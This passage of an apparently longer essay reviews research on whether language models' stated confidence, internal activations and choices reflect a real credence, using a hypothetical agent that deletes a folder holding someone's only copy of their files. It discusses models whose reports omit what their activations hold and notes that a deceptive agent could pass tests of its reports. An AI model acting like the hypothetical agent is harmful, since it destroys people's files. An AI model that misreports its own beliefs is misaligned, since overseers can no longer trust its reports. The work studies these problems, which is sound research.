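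Better calibration alone is weak evidence that a probe has found a hidden, more accurate credence. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model's overconfidence is more a failure of self-report than of self-knowledge, but their probe separated right answers from wrong ones no better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.756 against 0.758). The probe's advantage was that its probabilities were closer to how often the model is right, which it had learned from thousands of graded forecasts. Anyone with those grades could correct the stated numbers directly, by reading 93% as 70% and 75% as 44%. The researchers made a correction of this kind for a model that solves mathematics problems and had learned to state its confidence. The corrected ratings had a lower calibration error than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143.

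Other results from the study are harder to explain as a change of scale. For GLM-4.5-Air, a model without special training in forecasting, the probe's AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for stated confidence. The probe's advantage was 0.11 after the researchers removed runs in which the reasoning had already revealed a probability. This model's activations did contain information that was missing from its stated confidence.

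The researchers also removed one news article at a time from the forecasting model's input. In 460 cases, this moved the stated forecast by more than 5 percentage points, and in 107 of those the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. The probe's output still moved in those 107 cases, by 6.5 points on average, and in the same direction as the forecast 79% of the time. Evidence can therefore affect both a model's internal state and its answer without measurably changing its written reasoning. This doesn't show that the state the probe detects produced the new forecast, because removing the article could have changed the two separately.

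### Errors that a probe detects and the model does not mention

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and secretly replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. The wrong answer might be off by one, ten times too large or in the wrong unit. The researchers tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. In all five setups, a linear probe separated altered problems from unaltered ones with an AUROC above 0.98.

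The probe could detect types of error it had not been trained on. When the researchers trained it on four types of error and tested it on the fifth, its AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every type and model. It generalised better than the probes Levinstein and Herrmann tested, though only within arithmetic.

Almost none of this information showed in what the models wrote. Without extended reasoning, they expressed no doubt on any of the 258 problems each attempted. When asked for a rating, they almost always gave one of two values, and answers with the higher rating were wrong about as often as those with the lower. The probe was no better than chance at picking out the altered problems in which the error spoiled an otherwise correct answer (AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53).

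That last result does not show that the models ignored the information. If a probe gives a high reading for nearly every altered problem, its readings do little to rank those problems. The models also got only 23% to 31% of unaltered problems right, so many of their failures had nothing to do with the planted error. In a more informative test, the researchers had models redo the suspect step and continue from the new answer. The share of altered problems that the probe flagged fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but the models did not get more answers right. Goel and colleagues claim only that a probe can decode the error from the activations, and leave open whether the model uses that information.

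Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder, and a log in its context shows that the nightly backup stopped in March. Suppose also that a probe can distinguish the agent's activations on this log from its activations on one in which the backup still runs. The agent then has the information in one sense, but it may never have connected the log with the folder.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

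If a model's ratings leave out information that its activations contain, the ratings may depend on different internal states from the ones that hold that information. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested this on three model families with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had a model answer each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict, from activations recorded before any answer, how often the model would be right. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the actual success rate. They trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model would state if asked to rate its chances without solving the problem.

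A linear probe's weights define a direction in activation space, so Miao and Ungar could measure the angle between the two probes. The cosine of this angle, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar infer that the model represents how likely it is to be right separately from how confident it will say it is, and that its ratings are poor because it fails to read out information it already has.

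The angle is weaker evidence than it looks. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Perpendicular directions can also give matching readings. For example, if two activations are both 1 on one question, both 2 on a second and both 3 on a third, a probe that reads only the first activation and a probe that reads only the second have a cosine of 0 but give the same reading on all three questions. Comparing two single directions can miss shared information, so Miao and Ungar also compared groups of ten directions, which were about as far apart as random groups.

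The relation between the confidence and accuracy directions also depends on the method and the prompt. Miao and Ungar instead found the confidence direction by subtracting the average activations for low confidence from those for high confidence, and did the same for accuracy. The cosine between the two directions then reached 0.26 when the model only rated its chances of solving a problem. When the model rated its chances and solved the problem in one reply, the cosine fell to −0.63, which means the directions were largely opposite. A working agent is more like the second case because it has to judge a risk while carrying out a task.

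Other experiments also suggest that ratings leave out information available inside the model. In Cacioli's small Gemma model, whose ratings were nearly uninformative before its extra training, a probe on the middle layer had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.55 for the ratings. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training reduced the gap between Llama-3-8B's average stated confidence and its accuracy from 52 points to under 5. Training seemed mainly to change how the later layers turned the model's internal state into a rating.

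Miao and Ungar also changed the rating directly by adding different amounts of a confidence pattern to Llama-3.1-8B's activations. This moved the model's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. They then used the accuracy probe to set the amount for each question, which cut the calibration error of another model, Mistral-7B, from 35 points to 3. The corrected ratings are useful to a user, but they repeat the probe's estimate in the model's words, so they aren't independent evidence that the model believed it.

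### The four-phase experiment

To find out whether a model's internal confidence guides its behavior, researchers have to change that confidence and observe the result. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes such an experiment, in which models could decline to answer. The experiment covered four models, but most of the detailed results are for GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B.

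In the first phase, each model answered 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options and could not decline. The researchers recorded the token probability of the chosen answer, rescaled to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. In a separate step, they asked the model to rate its answer. They took both measures before the model had any opportunity to abstain.

The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The instructions warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 57%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 64% to 69%. Its token probabilities from the first phase predicted when it would abstain, and their effect was about ten times that of the question's difficulty. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. In all four models, the separate ratings improved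 the prediction further, even though they were worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The third phase tested causation in Gemma, whose activations the researchers could alter. They first measured its margin on each question, meaning the probability of its best answer minus the probability of abstaining. From the questions Gemma had answered correctly, they chose 25 with a large margin and 25 with a small one, and subtracted the average activations for the small-margin group from those for the large-margin group. They could add the resulting pattern to Gemma's activations to raise its confidence or subtract it to lower its confidence. The changes were at most 6% of the activations' usual size.

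On 500 new questions, Gemma abstained 28% of the time without any intervention. It abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest intervention the researchers tried for lowering its confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest they tried for raising it. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was only slightly lower with its confidence raised (54%) than with it lowered (59%).

In the fourth phase, the researchers varied the threshold for abstaining instead of the models' confidence. They told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated value, which ranged from 0% to 100%. The threshold and the confidence measured in the first phase had effects of about the same size on GPT-4o's choices, but GPT-4o was much more cautious than instructed. When its confidence was 80%, it should have been equally likely to abstain or answer at a threshold of 80%, but it reached that point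 at 46%. DeepSeek's model reached it at 76%. The researchers also read GPT-4o's token probabilities during this phase. These predicted its choices so well that knowing the threshold added little, which suggests that the probabilities already reflected the decision. An investigator who measures an agent's confidence as it chooses may therefore be measuring its decision.

The researchers also trained probes on Gemma's activations from the first phase, just before it answered. The activations explained 58% of the variation in its token probabilities and 39% in its ratings. Given the activations, neither outward measure helped to predict the other. The activations were also better than the two measures combined at predicting whether Gemma would later abstain, but the source of this extra information is unknown. They were poor at predicting whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.59.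 The information that predicted abstention was therefore mostly not knowledge of whether the answer was right, although it could still have been a mistaken opinion about that.

### What causal evidence adds

A correlation between a probe's output and a model's choice does not show that the internal state affects the choice. Both could depend on something else in the text, such as an unfamiliar name that lowers the probe's output and separately makes the model decline. In the third phase, the question and instructions stayed the same and only the activations changed, so the intervention must have caused the change in abstention.

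The state altered by the intervention may include a tendency to answer as well as confidence that the answer is right, because the researchers built the pattern from the margin between answering and abstaining. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the four answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that links confidence to choice. But Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability, so any large enough shift towards the answers would make it answer. The 67% could therefore reflect a change in belief or in willingness to answer. Evidence of belief would be stronger if raising the model's confidence in one setting also led it to accept better odds in another.

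Steering shows that changing Gemma's activations can alter its choices, but not that a given state affected a particular choice. To show that, researchers would need to replay the occasion with the state removed or changed and see whether the choice changes. In the folder case, they could restore the text as it stood before the command, shift the activations from "probably an only copy" to "probably backed up" and measure how much more likely the deletion becomes.

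### Translating activations into text

A probe measures only what its training labels define, so an investigator has to suspect a danger before training a probe for it. Some newer tools use a language model to describe activations in ordinary words. Such a tool might produce "this folder may be the only copy" for the disk-space agent, even if nobody had trained a probe for lost files.

The observer's own inferences are a bigger problem here than with a linear probe, because the translator is a language model that knows a great deal about folders, backups and careless deletions. If the activations contain only "thesis" and "shared disk", the translator could add a worry about the only copy because it would be plausible. Researchers could check for this by comparing pairs of runs that differ in one fact the translator could not guess, such as whether a randomly chosen folder has a backup. If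 the description changes with the fact, at least that part of it comes from the activations. The researchers would then need to alter the activations to match a different description and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

Even an accurate description may not be precise enough. "May be the only copy" could describe a credence of 0.5% or 60%. The phrase would be evidence that the agent saw some risk, which is all Albuquerque requires of the agent's own beliefs, but Alexander and Ferzan would still need a number.

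### Information that is present but unused

Activations have a clear advantage on one of the tests for blame, because an investigator can read them as they were when the agent issued the command, without asking a question that might create a new judgement. If the developer has kept the full text, the investigator can reproduce the activations almost exactly by running it through the same network again.

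A probe may track something other than the harm. Most of the experiments here concern whether an answer is right, so a probe trained on them would need new tests before it could be used for data loss. A probe trained on lost files might respond to any loss, including the loss of files that have copies elsewhere. To isolate the relevant harm, the training examples would have to include many folders that differ only in whether they have a backup.

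A probe's formula always produces a degree, so its output alone doesn't show that anything in the network varies by degrees. Miao and Ungar's results are better evidence that something does, because their probe tracked success rates and larger interventions moved ratings further. These results are still far less precise than the folder case requires. The forecasting probe's average error is 4.4 percentage points, more than four times the 1% threshold. Checking a probe on rare harms is also slow, since a true risk of 0.5% produces only about five losses in 1,000 deletions.

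Information that a probe reads easily can still fail the remaining two tests, availability and guidance. A probe that separates folders with backups from folders without them shows that the difference is somewhere in the activations, but not that the agent could have mentioned the danger, reasoned about it or acted on it. In the arithmetic experiments, models carried a clear trace of an error and still wrote as if nothing were wrong. On Zimmerman's view such a trace is not awareness, and on Levy's it doesn't count either unless it was both easy to retrieve and already guiding the agent. On Sher's view, it could help show that the agent was able to recognise the danger. Whether unused information should ever excuse an agent is a separate question.

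An investigator must also distinguish information that an agent doesn't use from a danger that it recognises and doesn't care about. Suppose researchers change the disk-space agent's internal state from representing a 60% risk to representing almost none, and the agent remains just as likely to delete the folder. The state may have had no connection to the choice. Or the agent may have recognised the risk and given it no weight, in which case changing its estimate of the risk wouldn't change its decision. On a quality-of-will view, the agent is more blameworthy in the second case, but investigators who checked only whether the deletion became less likely would clear it.

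The researchers could separate these cases by giving the agent its own reason to care about the files, for example by telling it that its task will fail if any of them disappear. If the same shift now changes whether it deletes the folder, the agent can use the information when the loss matters to it. If the shift still changes nothing, and the agent never warns the user or makes a copy first, the 60% is more likely to be an estimate that only the probe computes.

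## Bets and other choices under risk

When researchers alter an agent's activations and watch whether it still deletes a folder, they use its choice as evidence of what it expected. The betting account of credence also starts from choices. In the 1920s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey described the degree of a belief as roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". On this account, an investigator would judge whether the disk-space agent expected a loss by what it was prepared to bet that one would occur.

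### From a price to a probability

Suppose someone offers the agent a ticket that pays $1 if the folder is somebody's only copy and nothing otherwise. The agent would buy the ticket for anything under 5 cents and sell it for anything over, so the ticket's fair price is 5 cents. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, define an agent's betting rate as the fair price divided by the prize, which here is 5%. On the betting interpretation, this rate is the agent's credence, because a ticket with a 5% chance of paying $1 is worth 5 cents on average.

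The price gives the credence only if each extra cent is worth as much to the agent as the last. Ramsey avoided this assumption by using utilities. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, sets out the formula, which for the ticket is

P(only copy) = (U(ticket) − U($0)) / (U($1) − U($0))

where U is utility. If the ticket's utility lies one twentieth of the way from that of nothing to that of $1, the credence is 5%. To measure utilities without already knowing any credences, Ramsey began with a proposition that doesn't matter to the agent in itself, such as that a coin will land heads. If the agent doesn't mind whether a prize depends on heads or on tails, it treats the two as equally likely. Anything it values exactly as much as that bet then has a utility halfway between winning and losing, and further bets fill in the rest of the scale.

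The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that an agent's prices for a set of bets obey the rules of probability exactly when nobody can combine those bets into a guaranteed profit at the agent's expense. Such a combination is called a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied the theorem to 15 models by asking how likely a share's daily return was to be within various ranges. In one set of answers, the probabilities were 40% for a moderate fall, 38.33% for a moderate rise and 81.67% for a moderate move in either direction. At these prices, a trader could buy two tickets that each pay $1, one on the fall and one on the rise, for 78.33 cents in total, sell a $1 ticket on the combined range for 81.67 cents, and keep about 3 cents whatever happened.

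Andrews and Sarkar treated models' stated probabilities as betting prices. On average, a trader could guarantee a profit of 0.2 cents per dollar staked against the most coherent model and about 20 cents against the least coherent. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make a model's answers ten times as exploitable. None of the models placed a bet, so the results concern stated confidence. Coherence is also a weak standard for foresight, because an agent that is wrongly certain every folder has a backup can be perfectly coherent and still destroy files without expecting to.

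Savage's theorem starts from preferences among acts and requires neither money nor prices. But it requires a great many hypothetical choices, and offering an agent a choice can change its beliefs. Rabinowicz and Eriksson call this the problem of interference. For example, if someone offers the disk-space agent a bet on whether the folder has a backup, the agent may take the offer as a sign that it might not have one.

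### Credences without preferences

The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagine a Zen monk who believes that Mount Everest, and not K2, stands across the valley from him. He is indifferent among all things, so he prefers no bet to any other. If such a monk is possible, having a credence can't consist in having preferences. A language model might likewise have a view of how likely a loss is without preferring any outcome to any other, and then we could learn nothing about that view from its choices.

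Elliott accepts that the monk example refutes any account on which credences are just an agent's current preferences, but doubts that many people have held such a view. Nearly every formal theory of decision contains something like the betting formula, and it helps to explain why one belief can be twice as strong as another, but Elliott doesn't offer it as a definition. The monk example is still compatible with a weaker link between credence and choice, because the monk's credence about Everest could be a state that would determine how he bet if he came to want something. The same idea motivates giving the disk-space agent its own reason to protect the files and then checking whether its estimate of the risk affects what it does.

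Lyle Zynda objects that theorems like Savage's don't prove that an agent has probabilities in its head, because belief strengths that aren't probabilities could produce the same choices. Suppose an agent's choices fit expected utility with a 5% credence in the loss. Each credence p can be replaced with a number b = 9p + 1, which runs from 1 to 10, so that 5% becomes 1.45. An agent that had beliefs of strength b, and weighted outcomes by (b − 1)/9, would make exactly the same choices. But its belief strengths would break the rules of probability, since those for a proposition and its negation would add up to 11.

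This particular rescaling doesn't affect blame, because the 1% threshold for the folder becomes 1.09 and 1.45 is still above it. But Zynda's example shows that choices determine a credence only if the investigator assumes how the agent turns beliefs and values into acts. Even with that assumption, any behaviour can look rational given strange enough beliefs and preferences, as Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs*. Ordinary beliefs and preferences are enough to make deleting the folder look rational.

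### One deletion and two agents

Suppose one agent has a 0.5% credence that deletion will destroy the only copy and counts that loss as 99. Its expected value of deleting is

0.995 × 1 − 0.005 × 99 = 0.5.

Another agent has a credence of 60% but counts the loss as only 0.5. Its expected value is

0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1.

Both figures are above zero, so both agents delete the folder. The first agent thought the deletion was safe enough, while the second thought it would probably destroy someone's only copy and hardly cared. On a quality-of-will view, the second agent is far more blameworthy. An investigator cannot determine from the deletion alone which agent carried it out.

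Watching more deletions helps less than one might expect. Suppose an agent deletes folders like this one whenever the gain is above 0.5 and otherwise leaves them alone. If p is its credence in the loss and L is how much the loss counts, the switch at 0.5 shows that

p × L / (1 − p) = 0.5.

A credence of 0.5% with a loss of 99.5 satisfies this equation, and so does a credence of 60% with a loss of 1/3. The switching point therefore determines only the combination of credence and concern, not the value of either one.

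A choice between two bets can separate an agent's credence in a harmful outcome from how much it wants to avoid that outcome. The agent can bet either that a folder holds the only copy of its files, or that a ball drawn from a bag of 1,000 numbered balls has a number no higher than n. Both bets win the same prize, so its value cancels out, and no files are at risk. An agent that switches to the ball once n is above 5 has a credence of about 0.5% that the folder is the only copy, and one that switches only above 600 has a credence of about 60%. The method fails for an agent that doesn't want the prize, or that would value it differently if the folder were the only copy.

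Researchers have more often used a model's stated probabilities and its choices to infer what it values. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* with four models that had to diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. They estimated the relative weight each model gave to missing a disease, raising a false alarm and deferring. Combined with the stated probabilities, these estimates accounted for 61% to 82% of a model's choices, depending on the model. The models' own general descriptions of their weights accounted for only 24% to 58%. An agent's stated concern for other people's files may therefore be a poor guide to how much weight it gives them in its choices.

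Belief and concern also changed together. When the researchers gave the models correct probabilities, the models acted as if deferring had become worse, although the instruction was only about how likely the disease was. The fitted estimates of how bad an agent considers each outcome also depend on the probabilities it states, so an agent that understates a risk will seem to care more about the files than it does.

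### Stakes that exist only in the prompt

Experimenters usually pay people for successful bets, assuming that people want money. It is much less clear that a language model wants the dollars or points offered in a prompt.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether outcomes that models prefer can motivate them. Seven models repeatedly chose between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. A ranking fitted to some of these choices predicted 94% of the rest. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the text won. Other models judged the texts without seeing the promised outcomes. They preferred the text written for a high-ranked outcome over one written for a low-ranked outcome 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable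 from chance. When the prompt simply urged the model to do well, the judges preferred the result 77% of the time.

The promises had some influence, because the texts got worse when winning was tied to a harmful outcome. But the ranking a model reveals in one set of choices may not affect what it does elsewhere. Low effort is different from a bad bet, though, because a model can work out which bet the stated payoffs favour without wanting the winnings, much as a student can answer an exam question about an imaginary investor.

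*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) had models bet a fictional currency and reports that Qwen 3 Max Thinking behaved most like a disciplined bettor, staking more where it had a larger edge, although in one round it staked the minimum of one coin on every question. Hypothetical bets can therefore indicate how sure a model is, provided it uses its own estimate and not one it imagines for the bettor. They are much weaker evidence of how it weighs harm. To learn how much the disk-space agent cares about other people's files, an investigator needs to observe choices in which the agent believes the files are real.

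### Two tests that don't assume what a model wants

Since it is hard to say what a model values, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised two tests of reported beliefs that work without this information. The first requires a reported probability to contain everything that the agent's choices reveal about the outcome. Take 100 patients, each of whom a model says has a 30% chance of a disease. If the model acts on that belief alone, its choices among these patients can differ only by chance. The patients it diagnoses should then be ill as often as the others. If half of those it diagnoses are ill and only a fifth of the others are, the model's choices used information that its report left out. In symbols, a model passes if

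P(ill | report, choice) = P(ill | report).

The second test requires the model's choices to shift steadily as its reported probability rises. If it could only diagnose the disease or rule it out, it should diagnose more often at 60% than at 30%. Deferring complicates this, because it isn't obvious whether the model should defer more or less often as the probability rises. Yamin and colleagues therefore give each option a score, d, for how much better it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. If q is how often the model chooses each option at a given reported probability, then the average score

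Σ q × d

should never fall as that probability rises, and should go up whenever the mix of choices changes. A model passes if any set of scores, other than identical ones, produces this pattern. For example, scores of 0 for ruling the disease out, 0.4 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing it would do if the model moved from the first option through the second to the third.

Both tests apply to a wide range of agents, including those that choose partly at random. But the theory assumes that an agent's values depend only on what it chooses and what happens. An honest agent could fail the first test if, for example, it cared more about folders called "thesis" and those folders were more often the only copy. Its choices would then carry information about backups even if its reports were complete.

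Yamin and colleagues ran the tests on four medical tasks. Two used patient records, one for structural heart disease and one for diabetes. The other two used cases generated from a paediatric expert's models of fever and of crying in infants. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions. Each model reported its probability in one context and chose in another, so it couldn't make its choice fit a number it had just written.

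All 16 pairs of model and task failed the first test, even after the reported probabilities were corrected to match actual frequencies. But many of the failures were small. The researchers compared predictions of who was ill based on the model's report alone with predictions based on both its report and its choice. Adding the choice reduced the average squared error by about 15% for Llama, and by an average of between 5% and 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and both versions of GPT-5. For several pairs, there was no reduction.

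Nine of the 16 pairs clearly passed the second test. Six more showed no clear violation, but the models' choices might not have shifted between some levels of reported risk. The remaining pair, Llama on fever, failed. No model clearly passed on diabetes, so a model's choices may follow its reports on one subject but not on another.

A failure on the first test need not count against an agent. Suppose the disk-space agent reports a 5% chance that a folder is an only copy for many folders, but deletes just some of them, and those are hardly ever only copies. Its choices then track the risk better than its reports do, and a deletion is evidence that the agent put the chance for that folder below 5%. Failure also doesn't show that the agent has no credence. An agent that rounds 3% and 7% to 5% in its reports would fail if it acted on the exact figures.

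Passing would show that, over the cases tested, nobody could distinguish the model from a nearly rational agent that really held the reported beliefs. Yamin and colleagues describe this as closer to failing to refute a report than to proving it, and they note that a sophisticated deceiver could pass. Even an agent that simply reports a tenth of its credence, so that 60% becomes 6%, can pass both tests, because its reports carry the same information as its credences and put the cases in the same order. It looks exactly like an agent that believes the lower figures and worries more about the harm. The tests can therefore support the claim that a report reflects what an agent acts on, but they do not show that its numbers are on the right scale. Without the right scale, the reports cannot establish whether the agent's credence in a harm is above or below 1%.

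### Penalties for wrong answers

A more direct way to learn whether models act on their confidence is to raise the cost of being wrong. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, do this with RiskEval, a test from January 2026. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs a stated penalty, and abstaining earns nothing. By the same calculation as for committing to an answer, a model with confidence c should answer at a penalty of λ only if

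c > λ / (1 + λ).

At a penalty of 10, for example, the threshold is 91%.

Wang and colleagues gave ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, questions ranging from school mathematics to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The models almost never abstained, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100, and their stated confidence didn't change much with the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode stated an average confidence of 76%. At penalties of 10 or more, its decisions to answer or abstain matched the best choice given its stated confidence only 12% of the time. When an outside program made those decisions by applying the confidence threshold to the stated confidence, the model's average score, measured relative to the penalty, rose from −0.61 to −0.03. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost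 no difference.

The steady ratings could reflect either the models' credence in their answers or their readiness to stand behind them, which is largely what Kumaran takes stated confidence to be. Readiness should fall as the penalty rises, but these models kept answering, so theirs may not have fallen.

The models may also have been more confident than they said. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's true confidence may fit its decisions better than its stated confidence does. At a penalty of 100, however, a model that answers nearly everything would need a credence above 99% in nearly every answer to justify its choices, including answers it rates at 76%. It seems more likely that the models gave the penalty little weight, or that training had given them a habit of answering regardless of the penalty. Similarly, if the agent that deleted the folder would have finished its task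 whatever it expected to happen, the deletion is very weak evidence that it thought the risk was low.

Some models do adjust when the task is easier to work out. In the four-phase abstention experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o the confidence threshold itself, and its choices followed the threshold, if too cautiously. RiskEval's models had to derive the threshold from the penalty. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate errors of this kind from errors of belief. They gave models past cases from which they could infer the right probability, then asked for a probability and, separately, a decision with stated costs. They divide a model's avoidable loss into two parts:

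total loss = loss from a wrong belief + loss from not acting on the belief.

The first part is what the model would lose by choosing perfectly according to its reported probability. The second is how much worse its actual choice was, and it is negative if the actual choice was better than the one its report implied.

GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning lost nothing on the simplest problems, however the stakes were set. On harder problems, models like these lost mostly because their beliefs were wrong. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 often failed to act on the probabilities it reported. Even when Sun and colleagues supplied the probability, it chose the option that the probability favoured only 87% to 90% of the time. Part of the mismatch between reported probabilities and choices can therefore come from poor calculation rather than a hidden credence or indifference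 to the stakes. An agent that put the risk to the folder at 5%, cared about the files and miscalculated would still have foreseen the danger, but its deletion would show less ill will.

Sun and colleagues also trained models to make better decisions without rewarding accurate reports. The decisions improved but the reported beliefs did not, which suggests that the models had learned to go directly from the evidence to the choice. A behaviourist could still attribute a credence to the models based on those choices, but a mentalist would have little reason to expect a matching state inside the network.

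### Betting against one's own forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (November 2025) reported in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* that models often bet against the side their own stated probabilities favoured. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 366 questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. They first measured each model's confidence, as a stated number and from its token probabilities. Then they showed it the market's probability, gave it an imaginary $100 and told it to bet according to its own estimate.

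In one version, the prompt told the model to follow the Kelly criterion, a formula for the bet that maximises the average logarithm of a bettor's wealth. If the market's probability of "yes" is m and the bettor's is p, and p is higher, the share of wealth to bet on "yes" is

(p − m) / (1 − m).

In the prompt's example, p is 55.4% and m is 45.4%, so the right bet is $18.30. A model with a credence below 45.4% should bet on "no" instead.

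Each model chose the side favoured by its measured confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the other side in most cases. Arithmetic errors do not explain this in the stronger models, because GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet exactly the right amount when the event was a fair coin toss at unfair odds. The models also picked the same side in 85% to 90% of cases whether the prompt told them to maximise money or its logarithm, so their bets were consistent even though they depended on something other than the measured confidence.

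One possible explanation is that the model changed its belief. A model that had said 30% might raise its estimate to 50% after seeing a market price of 45%, and a bet on "yes" would then be consistent with its new estimate. The prompt warned that the market might be wrong, but it also asked for a fresh estimate, and Pal and colleagues compared the bet with the old one. This is the problem of interference again. The sample prompt for market questions also contained a worked example of a bet on "yes" and none on "no", which might have tilted some bets, whereas the coin-toss prompt had both. The results show that a probability from one context can be a poor guide to a choice in another, but not that a model bets against what it believes at the time.

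Models look more consistent when they give the probability and make the choice together. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts to solve coding problems. Each contract paid $1 for success and lost $1 for failure. For each one, a model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. Every model was overconfident, but its decisions were roughly rational given its own estimates. The models did poorly mainly because those estimates were too high.

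This result depends on estimating each model's attitude to risk from the same decisions. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts, although its predicted success rate fell only a little. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, but the model's credence in success may instead have fallen further than its stated predictions did, which would also fit the decisions.

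Other evidence also suggests that a number has more influence once it is in the context. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, fitted costs explained 75% of the choices of GPT-5 with high reasoning when it saw only the patient's details, and all of its choices when the prompt included the probability it had given earlier. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that, in laboratory optimisation tasks, the beliefs models state correlate strongly with the experiments they select. Smolin and Wilder add that mismatches between reported probabilities and bets are much rarer in the most capable models. So if the disk-space agent wrote "about 5%" before it issued the command, that figure is more likely to have shaped the deletion than one an investigator obtained separately. But answers and imaginary bets may not predict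 how agents with real tools handle danger.

### What a skipped precaution reveals

The disk-space agent could also have checked for a backup before deleting anything. Suppose a check costs c and always gives the right answer. The agent would then delete the folder only if it was safe, for an expected value of (1 − p) − c. Deleting without a check is worth (1 − p) − pL. Checking is therefore better whenever

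p × L > c.

If the check counts as a loss of 0.01 and the harm as a loss of 99, an agent should skip the check only if its credence in the harm is below about 0.01%, whereas the deletion alone implies a limit of 1%. An agent that deletes without making such an easy check must have seen almost no danger or cared very little, if it was weighing the odds at all. Whether an agent takes easy precautions is therefore more revealing than the harmful act, although it still shows only credence and concern combined.

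Comparing precautions can sometimes separate an agent's credence in a harm from how much it cares about that harm. Tom protects his own toddler from his dog but doesn't protect the neighbour's daughter. If the dog is equally likely to bite either child, a difference in credence can't easily explain the difference in care. An investigator could give the disk-space agent two folders, one belonging to the user and one to a stranger, with the same evidence about backups. If the agent checks only the user's folder, the most likely explanation is that it cares less about the stranger's files.

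Skipping every check is harder to interpret, because the danger may never have occurred to the agent. Nadia didn't slow down for the bend, and a driver who remembered the children and didn't care would have driven the same way. A behaviourist who assigns both drivers the same credence because they drove the same way misses the difference that matters most for blame.

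## Whether one degree of belief lies behind the different measures

An agent that reports a 5% risk and then acts as if the risk were under 1% might hold two different estimates. It might also hold a single estimate that its answer and its action both reflect imperfectly, much as two inaccurate thermometers can give different readings in the same room. Smolin and Wilder treat belief as a single hidden number of this kind. They tested whether an observer who infers that number from some of a model's responses can predict the others.

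### One number and many noisy responses

Smolin and Wilder give each case, such as a patient who may have kidney disease, one number z between 0 and 1. It stands for how strongly the language model believes that the patient has the disease. When the model reports a probability, its answers scatter around z with a variance of

z(1 − z) / (φ + 1),

where φ measures how precise its reports are. If φ were 15, for example, the standard deviation of the reports would be 12.5 percentage points for a z of 50% and about 5 points for a z of 5%. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern in older models, whose repeated judgements varied most in the middle of the scale, as people's do.

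Choices depend on z too. The odds that the model takes a precaution, meaning the probability that it does divided by the probability that it doesn't, are

(odds of harm at z / odds of harm at the threshold)^β.

The threshold is the value of z at which the model is as likely to take the precaution as not, and β measures how sharply its behaviour changes there. Suppose the disk-space agent has a credence of 5% (odds of 1 to 19), a threshold of 1% (1 to 99) and a β of 2. The odds that it leaves the folder alone are then (99/19)², or about 27 to 1, so it would delete the folder in about one run in 28. One deletion is therefore compatible with a steady credence of 5%. If β were 4, the agent would delete the folder only about once in 740 runs, so noise would be a much less plausible explanation for one deletion.

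Smolin and Wilder keep these formulas simple because, if z could affect responses in any way, a single number could encode any behaviour. They require the reports to centre on z and each precaution to become steadily more likely as z rises. They also treat the responses as independent of each other once z is fixed, so z has to account for all the agreement between them.

### How well the number predicts

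Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, models judged from survey data whether patients had chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a certain player was one. In the third, they predicted which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

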